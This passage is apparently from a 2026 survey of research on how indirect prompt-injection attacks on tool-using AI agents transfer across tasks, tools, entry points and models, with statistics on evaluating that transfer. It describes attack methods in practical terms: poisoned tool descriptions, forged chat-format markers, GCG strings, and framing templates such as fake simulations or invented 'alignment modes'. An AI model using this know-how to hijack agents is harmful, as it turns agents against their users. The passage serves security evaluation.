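Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, tested what happens when the attacker's stand-ins are wrong. The attacker disguises a malicious tool as a helper for some minor problem and wants the agent to call it whenever that problem comes up during a longer job. The attacker knows the general kind of task and the public tools it involves, and practises on five invented tasks. The trials described here all used Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, for both practice and testing, so the attacker practised on the right model.

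On three tasks that closely resembled the practice tasks, one version of the attack succeeded in 21 of 22 trials and the other in 20. Zhou and colleagues also tried the same texts on nine new tasks of the same three kinds. The published percentages work out to 43 successes in 66 trials (65%) for each version. The attack therefore succeeded about 30% less often when the attacker anticipated the right kind of task but misjudged the specific one. An untuned poisoned description succeeded in about 15% of trials on the new tasks.

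Misjudging the number of tools may weaken an attack more. Zhou and colleagues compared a text prepared in an environment with three tools with texts prepared in environments closer to the real one, using one task and six trials per condition.

| Tools the agent has | Text prepared with 3 tools | Text prepared with a matching tool set | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.7% | 100% | 0.67 |
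| 5 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 0.80 |
| 8 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0% | 66.7% | 0 |

With 20 tools, the difference is zero of six trials against four of six. The trials all come from one task, so they may not be independent. Even if they were, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The steady decline in the middle column makes a real effect more plausible.

ToolHijacker worked with a library of 9,650 tools, while this attack failed with 20. One likely reason is that ToolHijacker's retriever cut the library to five tools before the language model chose, so the model never had more rival tools to choose from than the attacker had practised against. When Shi and colleagues practised with only one rival tool, the success rate fell by 16 points for one version and 50 for the other as the shortlist grew. If this is right, an attacker needs to know how many tools the model chooses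 from at once, and the size of the whole library matters much less.

### Arriving at the right step

An agent may finish its work before it reaches the planted text. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) moved the planted text from the first tool result to the second, third, fourth and fifth in 20 scenarios. The target was GPT-4o mini. The counts below are out of 20 runs.

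| Tool result with the text | Stopped before reaching it | Read it, did not comply | Complied | Compliance among runs that read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 6 | 12 | 67% |
| Second | 13 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| Third | 13 | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| Fourth | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The overall success rate dropped from 60% to 20% when the text was in the second result instead of the first, mostly because the agent stopped before reaching it. In one scenario, the user asked what meetings were scheduled that week. The agent answered after checking the calendar and never read the text, which was in the contact list Rashidi had expected it to check next. Compliance among the runs that read the text also fell, but only seven runs read it at each of the second and third steps, too few to show a trend.

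The zeros for the fourth and fifth results are weak evidence about longer jobs, because every scenario called for only three tools. Rashidi also counted the agent's tool calls to judge whether it had read the text. This method can misclassify a run, for example if the agent calls the tools out of order. In one case, the agent called the third tool first.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did not comply at any step. But with the text in the first result, it called no tools in nine of the 20 runs, so only the other 11 tested its resistance. A model that answers without looking anything up will score well on such a security test whether or not it can recognize an injection.

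An attacker benefits most from knowing which source the agent opens first. This is easier to guess than the whole sequence of steps, since a question about meetings almost always leads the agent to the calendar.

Timing can matter even when the text stays in the model's input throughout. Zhou and colleagues put a simple poisoned description in a 20-round job and varied the round in which the problem it mentioned came up. For most models, the attack failed when the problem came up after the early rounds, although the description was still in the input. When they began the model's reasoning with a phrase acknowledging the problem, Qwen-2.5-7B went from never calling the malicious tool to calling it about 90% of the time. The model could evidently still act on the description but had stopped connecting it with the problem.

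An attacker rarely knows when such a problem will come up. Zhou and colleagues prepared their texts on situations from many rounds, and the attacks' success did not steadily decline in later rounds. As with the universal wrappers, preparing on varied cases meant that the attacker did not need to know the specific case in which the text would be used.

### In a tool's output or its description

An outsider who controls a tool can plant text in the tool's output or in its description. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, May 2026) compared the two for 13 models in all four AgentDojo suites. It put the same text, byte for byte, in one place or the other and kept the user task, attack goal and success check unchanged.

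Which place worked better for the attacker depended on the model. The average success rate was 37.5% for text in outputs and 31.5% for text in descriptions. Against Gemini 3 Flash, attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time through outputs and 74.6% through descriptions, while against GPT-4.1 the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. Against GPT-5.4, attacks through outputs never succeeded in any suite, but those through descriptions succeeded 29.4% of the time on average.

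As a result, 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%) changed order in the safety ranking between the two entry points. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so in this group a model's rank on one entry point barely predicted its rank on the other.

Testing only outputs underestimated a model's worse score by a median of just 1.4 points. The average was 9.1 points, mostly because of large underestimates for Gemini 3 Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4).

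Some of the low scores on outputs could come from agents that never called the attacker's tool, rather than from agents that resisted the attack. A model sees a tool's description from the start, but it sees the output only if it calls the tool.

#### Choosing without access to the target

Sakib and colleagues also tested whether results from familiar workplaces can predict where a model is weak in a new one. For each model, they left out one suite, found which entry point had worked better on average in the other three, and chose that entry point for the suite they had left out. The choice was right in 40 of 52 cases (76.9%).

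| How the attacker chooses the entry point | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Always the description | 31.5% |
| At random | 34.5% |
| Always the output | 37.5% |
| Whichever worked better on the same model in three other suites | 44.0% |
| Whichever works better in the target suite itself | 46.5% |

An attacker who knows the model but can't test the victim's agent could choose an entry point by running the same model on invented tasks. This would work nearly as well as testing both entry points in the victim's workplace. The transfer ratio is 44.0/46.5, or 0.95, compared with 0.81 for an attacker who always uses the output.

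The estimate is rough because it comes from only 13 models, whose results vary widely. The 95% confidence interval is 59.6% to 92.3% for the accuracy, and -1.5 to 18.2 points for the 6.6-point gain over always using outputs. The pattern also did not hold as well for models from an unseen provider, so an attacker who doesn't know the model is left with roughly what the top three rows of the table show.

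Many attackers can't choose where their text enters the agent. Someone who can only send an email, for example, can't edit a tool's description. A tool's publisher can write in both places at once and so wouldn't need to know which is weaker, but Sakib and colleagues did not test the two together.

How well defenses worked also depended on the entry point. In a smaller test with three models in the Banking suite, repeating the user's request cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks through tool descriptions went from 51.1% to 54.6%. Withholding tools that the task didn't seem to need stopped both kinds of attack, but the agents then completed only 27.1% of user tasks, down from 64.6%. An attacker who learns that a company has hardened its agent against malicious documents may therefore do better by publishing a tool with a malicious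 description.

### Channels in a running agent

The experiments above mostly used simulated tools. *LivePI* tested OpenClaw, an agent program, on a real server with working email, chat and web access, and a cryptocurrency wallet. The May 2026 study ran 169 attacks on each of five models. The middle column below lists what must happen before the agent reads the text or runs the code.

| Channel | What the attacker relies on | Cases per model | ASR across the five models |
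|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | Membership in a chat that the agent follows | 15 | 100% for all |
| Code repository | The agent installs or imports the attacker's package | 4 | 50% to 100% |
| Local file | The user asks the agent to complete a to-do list in that file | 50 | 0% to 50% |
| Email | The user asks the agent to check and answer recent emails | 50 | 2% to 20% |
| Web tutorial | The user asks the agent to follow that tutorial | 50 | 0% to 20% |

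The last three rows allow the fairest comparison, because they use the same ten techniques and five goals. Averaged over the models, attacks succeeded in about 25% of cases through files, 9% through email and 4% through the tutorial. The order varies by model: attacks on GLM-5 succeeded in 50% of the file cases and 6% of the email cases, while attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none of the file cases and 2% of the email cases. The user's requests also differed, and an instruction hidden in a to-do list has an advantage if the user has just told the agent to complete the list.

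In these three rows, the researchers chose requests that made the agent open the planted text, so the rates don't account for how likely an agent is to open it in ordinary use. That likelihood probably varies widely. Many people ask an agent to go through their recent email, but very few will send it to one particular tutorial. An attacker who can't influence which pages the user picks should expect a rate far below the tutorial's 4%.

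In a repository attack, the harmful code runs when the agent imports the package, so the model doesn't have to obey any text. The tests covered only four cases per model, which is enough to show that such attacks can work but too few to estimate how often they do.

Attacks through group chat succeeded every time, in large part because of the software around the model. OpenClaw labelled messages from any member of the group as coming from the user, but labelled emails and web pages as tool results. The attacker could also address the agent directly, without waiting for its owner to ask for anything. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted nearly all other attacks, and 15 of the 18 that succeeded against it came through group chat. Those attackers only had to be in the group, and didn't have to predict a request, get into a search result or guess which file the agent would open.

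## Not knowing which model runs the agent

An attacker who gets a text in front of an agent may still not know which model will read it. Companies don't have to disclose the model behind an agent and can replace it without notice. Let s(a, m) be the success rate of text a on model m, and p(m) the probability that the target runs m. An attacker who has to pick one text without knowing the model can expect at best

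max over a of [Σ p(m) × s(a, m)],

while an attacker who learns the model first can expect

Σ p(m) × [max over a of s(a, m)].

An attacker gains nothing from knowing which model runs the agent if the same text works best against every model, even if some models are much more robust than others. The gain is large if each model needs a different text.

An attacker who doesn't know which model runs an agent can still test drafts of the manipulative text on it if they can sign up for the same product. An attacker without that access has to develop the text on another model and hope that it also works on the agent.

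### A competition with anonymous models

The largest body of evidence comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools (18), write code (15) or operate a computer through its screen (8). In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer.

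The organizers gave the models random labels that differed for each entrant, so entrants didn't know which company's model they were attacking. They could still send it drafts and read its replies. As mentioned earlier, they also knew a lot about the conversation and the attack goal.

The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every exploratory draft as an attempt. Entrants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus 4.5 in 13. The 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results mostly reflect a few dozen attackers.

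Entrants were able to succeed without being told the models' names. But no group of entrants was given the names, so the competition can't show how much knowing them would have helped.

### Replaying the winning texts

To measure transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran each one on all 13 models and on two that had not been in the competition. (Models that can't read images skipped the computer-use scenarios.)

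| Model that the texts had beaten | Texts | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Texts that worked on the most robust model also worked on almost every other model, while texts that worked on a weak model transferred only to other weak models. An attacker who doesn't know the target's model should therefore develop the text on the most robust model available, if they can make the extra attempts this requires. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that such texts exploit weaknesses that most models share in how they follow instructions.

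Part of the pattern may come from the scenarios rather than the texts. The 44 texts from Opus 4.5 come from the few scenarios in which that model failed, and those may be easy to attack with almost any text. The 276 texts from Qwen3 VL must come from at least 31 scenarios, because each scenario contributed no more than nine. Comparing only the scenarios in which both models failed would show how much of the gap is due to the texts. Each of the Opus 4.5 rates is also uncertain by up to 15 percentage points either way, because it is based on only 44 texts.

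The replay is reassuring for a defender running Opus 4.5. About 67 of the 2,679 texts worked on that model, and at least 22 of those had been developed on it. At most about 1.7% of the texts developed on other models succeeded, even though each had already worked on at least one other model.

#### Texts that fail on their own model

Some attack texts failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model they had originally worked on. A text needed to work only once to enter the collection, so some may have worked by luck. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the texts worked again, similar to the results on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 VL.

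A transfer rate should therefore be compared with the rerun rate, not with 100%. If texts that worked on one model work again on that model 60% of the time and on a new model 45% of the time, they keep three-quarters of their success rate. Most of the shortfall from 100% on the new model would then come from unreliability the texts already had on the first. Dziemian and colleagues ran each text once per model, so their results can't show whether a text always works on half the models or works half the time on all of them.

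#### Copying between models

After a text worked on one model, entrants could adapt it for the next. A text listed as having beaten GPT-5 may have started as an attack on Claude, in which case its success on Claude would not show that it transfers to an unfamiliar model. This probably inflates the figures in the table.

Nobody could have adjusted a text to the two models from outside the competition. The 2,679 texts succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 35% of the time on Kimi K2 with its reasoning switched off. Gemini 3 Pro is the better test of an unknown model, since the competition had included Kimi K2 with reasoning. The same texts succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro's predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a collection of attacks can become much less effective when a company updates its model.

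In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about an earlier competition on the same platform, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred between models. Such a wide range would make sense if transfer depends heavily on which model was attacked first.

### Near-identical texts that worked on many models

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for attack texts that work across models with only a few words changed. They turned each successful attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, linked very similar pairs, and kept the five linked groups that spanned at least three scenarios.

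| What the texts have in common | Texts | Scenarios | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present the conversation as a simulation with a control panel | 63 | 21 | 9 |
| Claim to be a formal document that replaces the usual rules | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Use visual formatting to present rules as high priority | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| Assign the agent an invented "alignment mode" | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Open with harmless content such as a job application | 19 | 3 | 9 |

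The largest group succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models, counting every scenario and model in which some version of the text worked. No single text in the group is known to have done so. The group's 63 successes can cover at most a third of the 189 possible combinations of scenario and model.

Like the clusters in Lambda's article, these groups contain only successful attacks, sorted after the fact. One person wrote all 63 texts in the largest group, and three others each wrote one of the next three groups, so persistence with a favorite template could explain much of the breadth. A separate analysis of all attempts supports this suspicion, since attacks that framed the situation as a simulation, game or fiction succeeded 3.7% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. The template is only part of that category and may have done better. Still, the breadth of the group is weak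 evidence that an attacker could send the template to an unknown model and expect it to work.

### Strings optimized on one model

Human entrants mostly wrote readable text, whereas GCG builds a string by choosing individual tokens using a model's internals. It requires a model whose weights the attacker can download, so using it against a closed model always depends on strings transferring from an open one. Hofer and colleagues optimized such strings on Qwen3-4B and replayed them on seven other models. They used 20 pairs of user task and attack goal, and replayed only strings that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. An attacker could select strings the same way without access to the target.

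| Target model | Single-task strings | Share of source rate kept | Universal strings | Share of source rate kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | | 47.5% | |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 40% | 36.0% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 40% | 29.6% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 35% | 22.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 3% | 7.7% | 16% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 4% | under 2% | under 5% |

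The universal strings started from a lower rate but did better on every larger Qwen model. Optimizing them over many contexts may have made them less dependent on the details of the source model as well as of any one task.

Some of the transfer within the Qwen family may come from the plain statement of the attack goal that each string surrounds. On Qwen3-4B, that statement alone succeeded about 25% of the time in Slack and 20% in Banking. Testing the statement alone on each larger model would show how much the strings added.

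Hofer and colleagues conclude that these strings are largely specific to a model family. But the models they tested from other families were also much more robust than Qwen3-4B, which could also explain the result. Among those models, the strings succeeded most often on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was probably the least robust. Even on that model, AgentDojo's readable, handwritten "important message" succeeded about three times as often as the universal strings in tests by Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, though on a different set of cases.

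#### Why readable text may transfer better

GCG exploits how one set of weights responds to one exact sequence of tokens. Another company's model has different weights and usually splits the same text into different tokens, so the text may not produce the sequence that GCG optimized. Models of one family tend to share a tokenizer and much of their training, so an optimized sequence is more likely to work on several of them. A readable claim, such as one that the user has already approved a payment, works through its meaning, and all these models learned roughly the same meanings from human writing.

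Older experiments support this. In 2024, Pasquini and colleagues found that a trigger optimized from scratch on one open model did worse than the best handwritten trigger on two of three other models. When they started the search from a handwritten trigger, the resulting trigger was slightly weaker on the original model but beat the handwritten triggers by 170% on the others.

Unreadable text can transfer between models, however. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) optimized garbled prompts on the open model Vicuna to produce the same responses as ordinary prompts. On every other model tested except Claude 3 Haiku, more than half of the 100 garbled prompts produced a response that GPT-4 judged fully faithful to the original request. Two differences from GCG attacks on agents may explain why these prompts transferred. The searches started from prompts written by GPT-4, so some readable wording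 may have survived. The prompts also made ordinary requests, which the models had not been trained to resist.

The 276 readable texts from Qwen3 VL worked on weak models from several companies but failed on Opus 4.5. For readable attacks, the target's robustness seems to matter more than which company made it. An attacker who uses readable text therefore needs to know roughly how robust the model is, while one who uses optimized strings needs to know its family.

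### Guessing the model's chat format

The markers that separate the parts of an agent's input differ between model families. An attacker who knows them can forge them to make part of an email look like a new message from the user. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured how much the right markers add by wrapping the same plain override in either the target model's own format or another model's. The table shows results from three AgentDojo suites. The last column averages the five or six foreign formats tried on each model.

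| Target model | No markers | Own format | Foreign formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 54.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% | 4.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | 7.9% |
| Grok-2 | 6.2% | 19.3% | 2.5% |
| Average | 5.2% | 32.4% | 8.5% |

The transfer ratio is 8.5/32.4, or 0.26. Few other facts about a target have had their value to an attacker measured this clearly. Other models' formats worked better when they resembled the target's own. On Qwen3-235B, for example, Kimi K2's format reached 47.0%, while GLM-4.5's did slightly worse than using no markers.

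On the InjecAgent benchmark, a wrong format lowered the attack's average success rate over the six models from 15.2% with no markers to about 11.3%, while the right format raised it to 45.7%. Most of the drop came from Llama 4, where other models' formats halved a high rate. By the formula used earlier for names, guessing the format raises the expected success rate if the guess is right with a probability above (15.2 − 11.3) / (45.7 − 11.3), or about 11%. The threshold for a user's name in the 2024 results was much higher, at 99%, because the right name helps the attacker far less than the right format does.

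The formats of closed models are secret, but an attacker who knows which company made the model can borrow the format of one of that company's open models. In AgentDojo, the borrowed format worked best of the seven tested for all three closed models. It raised the attack's success rate from 6.4% to 40.1% on GPT-4o and from 8.2% to 37.0% on Grok-3, but only from 8.2% to 10.3% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In InjecAgent, other formats worked better for all three, so knowing the company doesn't reliably identify the best format.

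An attacker who has no clue which model runs the agent can include the formats of many models at once. Chang, Jun and Lee combined the formats of six models in a random order and tested the mixture on three of them. It succeeded more often than text without markers on all three, and its success varied less than that of a single format chosen at random. The mixture included each target's own format, so the test doesn't cover a model whose format the attacker has never seen. Software could strip known markers from outside content, but altered markers might get through, and the attack still succeeded more often than plain text after a tenth of the markers' characters were randomly changed.

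The Arena results suggest that imitating a model's input can also help an attack transfer to other models. The three strategies with the highest transfer rates, each around 30%, used fake delimiters, invented user and assistant messages, or a ready-made tool call.

### What an attacker can learn in advance

An attacker can also reuse lessons from earlier attacks instead of the attack texts themselves. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, introduced PIMiner, a system that builds a library of attack strategies from its past attacks. They built the library in August 2026 or earlier by attacking GPT-5 nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 20 AgentDojo cases and 20 of the Arena scenarios. They then stopped updating it and used it to attack nine models on other cases from the same two sources, with Claude Opus 4.7 writing the attack texts. The table shows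 the share of cases in which at least one of up to ten tries succeeded.

| Target model | Used to build the library | Arena (21 cases) | AgentDojo (30 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 81.0% | 73% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Transfer may explain only part of the high rates on models absent from the training, because the attacker also learns from the target itself. Its library comes from other models, but it sees the target's final answer after each try, learns whether the attack succeeded, and takes notes on each finished case for use in later cases against the same model. It can query the target up to 210 times for the Arena cases and 300 for AgentDojo.

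Wang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time on four models that had not been used to build the library. The library and the notes between cases together added 19.8 points when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the attacks and 17.8 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, both weaker attack writers than Opus 4.7. The library alone added less, so most of PIMiner's success on a new model probably comes from a capable attacker revising its drafts against that model.

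Another test isolates the library's effect better. Wang and colleagues gave the library to an older search method that otherwise uses only its earlier tries on the current case. With Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the texts, success against GPT-4o mini rose from 14% to 52%, or from about three of the 21 cases to 11. In this test the advance knowledge did carry over to a different model, but that model was old and weak.

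PISmith, an earlier method, instead trains a separate attacker against each target, which typically takes tens of thousands of queries. On AgentDojo it reached 78% against GPT-4o mini and 81% against GPT-4.1 nano, while PIMiner, using a library built on other models, reached 73% and 63%. Dividing PIMiner's figures by PISmith's gives transfer ratios of 0.94 and 0.78. These ratios are rough because the two methods differ in much more than the model they learned on, and PIMiner could still adjust its texts to the target.

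PIMiner also receives the target model's name. When it chooses strategies for a case, it uses notes on which models each strategy has worked against, and these vary considerably between strategies. Of the 29 recorded successes with forged chat messages, 18 were against GPT-5 nano, the weakest of the four training models. All eight successes of another strategy, which imitates a person the agent already trusts, were against Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who didn't know the model would have to spend some of the ten tries finding out which strategies work against it. Wang and colleagues did not test PIMiner with the name hidden.

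### Models of late 2026

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have replayed fixed texts from one model on models released in the last few months. The newest target in Wang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was the easiest to manipulate on AgentDojo, where PIMiner succeeded in 93.3% of cases. An attacker therefore can't infer that a model is robust from its recent release date.

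The closest evidence on newer models comes from the experiments by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues described earlier. Notes from an older Gemini model helped a weak attacker on Gemini 3.8 Flash but barely helped a strong one. Those attackers had many tries at each scenario. For an attacker with one try at an unknown new model, the best available figure is still the 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which applies only to texts that had already worked against another model.

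## How held-out splits estimate transfer

The 16% on Gemini 3 Pro measures transfer because nobody had adjusted the texts to that model. A held-out split deliberately creates the same situation by keeping some cases out of development. The result on those cases estimates how well an attacker would do without a particular piece of knowledge about the target, but only if the cases are new in that respect.

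### Choosing what to hold out

| Held out | Question the split answers | What usually stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| User tasks | Does the attack work when the user asks for something else? | Tools, stored data, attack goals |
| Attack goals | Does it work for an action it was not developed on? | Tools, stored data, user tasks |
| Tools | Does it work when the goal needs an unfamiliar tool? | Kinds of agent and topic |
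| Stored data | Does it work when the names, files and messages are different? | Tools and tasks |
| Whole suites | Does it work in another workplace? | Model and entry point |
| Entry points | Does it work when it arrives by another route? | Model and tasks |
| Models | Does it work on a model that gave the attacker no feedback? | Everything else |
| Defenses | Does it work against a protection the attacker did not prepare for? | Everything else |

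Splitting a benchmark's cases at random holds out very little. In AgentDojo's Banking suite, for example, each user task appears in nine cases, one per attack goal. If a researcher moves a random fifth of the suite's 144 cases to the test set, the chance that all nine cases of a given user task end up there is less than one in a million. Nearly every task and goal in the test set will also have appeared in development, and only their combinations will be new. To imitate an attacker who doesn't know the user's request, researchers have to hold out all of a user task's cases, as CAISI did in Workspace.

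Even with that split, the attacker knows a lot about the environment. The 40 user tasks in Workspace share 24 tools, one inbox and one calendar. A text that names the calendar tool could work on every held-out Workspace task but fail on a banking agent, which has no calendar. A high score on held-out tasks is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work with a new set of tools. Testing that requires a split by tool, as Hou and colleagues used for SAVOR, or by suite, as Hofer and colleagues used when they kept Travel out of the training pairs.

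Holding out a suite changes the tasks, goals, tools and data together. This matches an attacker who knows nothing about the workplace, but it doesn't show which change caused a drop in attack success. The eight-pair test by Chen and colleagues had this problem because most of its pairs changed the user task, the goal and the domain at once. Researchers can narrow down the cause by also testing cases where only the task or only the goal is new.

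Stored data is the hardest item to isolate. Each AgentDojo suite comes with one set of dummy data, and none of the experiments described so far held out the data alone. A researcher could test this by generating new names, file numbers and messages while keeping the tools and tasks the same.

A single held-out suite also gives only one observation of how an attack does in a new workplace. Researchers can get more from a small benchmark by holding out each suite in turn and developing on the rest, as Sakib and colleagues did to predict the weaker entry point. With AgentDojo this gives four observations, although they are not fully independent because any two development sets share two suites.

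### Why one test set is not enough

A team developing an attack writes several texts, or runs a search several times, and keeps the best result. If the team chooses by test score, the chosen attack's score will be too high, because that score probably reflects some good luck on those particular test cases.

Suppose ten texts all have a true success rate of 20%, and a team tries each one on 50 test cases. The best of the ten will score about 29% on average, but it will average only 20% on fresh cases. With 500 test cases, the best score would average about 23%. The overestimate is also smaller if the texts tend to succeed on the same cases, because their scores then vary together.

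The usual remedy is to divide the cases into three sets. The team writes and revises its attacks on a development set, compares the finished candidates on a validation set, and runs only the best one on the test set. Hou and colleagues divided SAVOR's cases this way, but CAISI doesn't say how it picked the attack behind its 81% figure.

A team that has already compared many attacks on the test set can still set a stricter standard for calling one better. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies such a correction to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. With Holm's method and ten comparisons, the strongest result needs a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. This makes an attack that came out ahead by chance less likely to pass as a real improvement, but it doesn't lower that attack's inflated score.

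### The informed attack as a control

An attack's success rate may drop on a new suite only because that suite is harder to attack. When Hofer and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, plainly stating the attack goal worked about 25% of the time in Slack but almost never in Travel or Workspace. An attack text developed in Slack would therefore probably do worse in Travel, even if none of its persuasive force depended on Slack.

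An attack may fail on held-out cases because the cases are hard or because the attacker lacks knowledge of the environment. To tell these apart, researchers need a second attack on the same cases by an attacker who has that knowledge. The figures below are invented.

| | Familiar suites | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Attack made with knowledge of the target | 50% | 30% |
| Attack made without it | 40% | 12% |
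| Gap | 10 points | 18 points |
| Transfer ratio | 0.8 | 0.4 |

On the new suite, not knowing the environment lowers the attacker's success rate by 18 points, from 30% to 12%, so the transfer ratio is 12/30, or 0.4. The uninformed attack's success rate fell 28 points between suites, from 40% to 12%, but this overstates the loss of transfer because the informed attack also did worse on the new suite. If the ratio had stayed at 0.8, the uninformed attack would have scored 24%. By this estimate, 16 of the 28 points come from the harder suite and 12 from weaker transfer.

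The gap is the number of successes that knowledge adds per hundred attempts, which matters for estimating harm. The ratio allows comparisons between easy and hard targets, but it becomes unstable when the informed attack rarely succeeds. If the informed attack never succeeds, the ratio is undefined and the test can't measure the value of knowledge.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a safety test that finds no harm is hard to interpret without a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability being tested. The control shows how often the test would have detected that capability. In a transfer test, the informed attack plays a similar role by showing that an attacker can break the held-out cases at all. AgentDojo includes a more basic check, in which the agent receives each attack goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't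 complete the goal even then, a failed injection isn't evidence that the attacker knew too little.

The same model should write both attacks, so that they differ only in what the attacker knows. The informed attack also has to be strong, because a weak one makes transfer look better than it is.

The number of tries also changes the ratio. Suppose that the 12% and 30% are success rates for a single try, that every case is equally hard, and that tries are independent. With ten tries per case, the uninformed attacker would succeed at least once in 72% of cases and the informed attacker in 97%, so the ratio would rise from 0.4 to 0.74. Because repeated tries can make up for missing knowledge, a transfer ratio is hard to interpret without the number of tries per case.

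### How much 80 cases are worth

If the invented 12% and 30% came from 100 independent cases, treating them as two separate samples would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 29 points for the gap and 0.22 to 0.74 for the ratio. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a paired analysis instead, like the one described earlier for names. If the uninformed attack succeeded only on cases where the informed attack also succeeded, the paired interval for the gap would narrow to about 10.5 to 25.5 points.

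Cases from the same suite are rarely independent, however. They share tools, data and goals, so if one Slack case is easy to attack, the next one probably is too. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. Their standard correction gives the effective number of independent cases as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where n is the number of cases, m is the number per suite and r is the correlation between cases in the same suite. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines r as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. It is 0 if all suites are equally easy to attack, and 1 if every case in a suite has the same outcome.

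With r = 0.2, 80 cases in four suites are equivalent to 80 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 17, independent cases. A correlation of this size is realistic. *Indirect Prompt Injections*, by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, reports that AgentDojo's tool-naming attack on GPT-4o had success rates ranging from 14% in Workspace to 60% in Slack on their corrected version of the benchmark. Those rates imply an r of about 0.15, which would make 80 cases equivalent to about 21 independent ones.

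Adding cases to the same four suites barely helps. As m grows, the effective number approaches the number of suites divided by r, which is 4/0.2, or 20. AgentDojo's 949 cases would count as just under 20 independent cases if its suites were the same size. The actual number is lower because 560 of the cases are in the Workspace suite. Spreading 80 cases over 20 suites, with four in each, would make them count as 50. To answer a question about unfamiliar workplaces, a benchmark's builders should therefore add workplaces before they add tasks.

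Other benchmarks show how much r can vary:

- Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was three times as large after correcting for shared passages, so the questions were worth only about 1,000 independent ones.
- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, generates about 45 questions from each underlying rule. Its r is about 0.9, which reduces roughly 5,000 questions to about 130.
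- Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found an r of about 0.74 for math problems built from the same template, but only 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository.

The groups that matter most are usually the held-out units. SAVOR's test on OpenClaw-IPI had 60 cases from only three held-out families of goals. If the correlation r between cases in the same family were 0.2, those 60 cases would give about as much information as 12 independent ones. Its other test had 200 cases, five for each of 40 held-out tools, and with the same r they would be equivalent to about 111 independent cases.

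Researchers need to correct by suite when they use AgentDojo's four suites as a sample of the workplaces an attacker might meet, as they do in most claims about transfer. If they want to know only how an attack does on those four suites, the suites are the whole population, and differences between them add no uncertainty. In Qiu's variance formula, the term for differences between groups drops to zero when a test includes every group.

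Comparing two attacks on the same cases removes some of the problem, because a suite that is easy for both attacks doesn't affect the difference between them. The relevant r is then the correlation between those differences. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated it for pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a large exam-style benchmark with 14 subjects. The median was 0.001, but one pair reached 0.036, which cut the effective number of questions by a factor of about 31 because each subject has hundreds of questions. A comparison of informed and uninformed attacks could easily resemble that pair, since how much ignorance weakens an attack probably varies between workplaces.

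### When no attack succeeds

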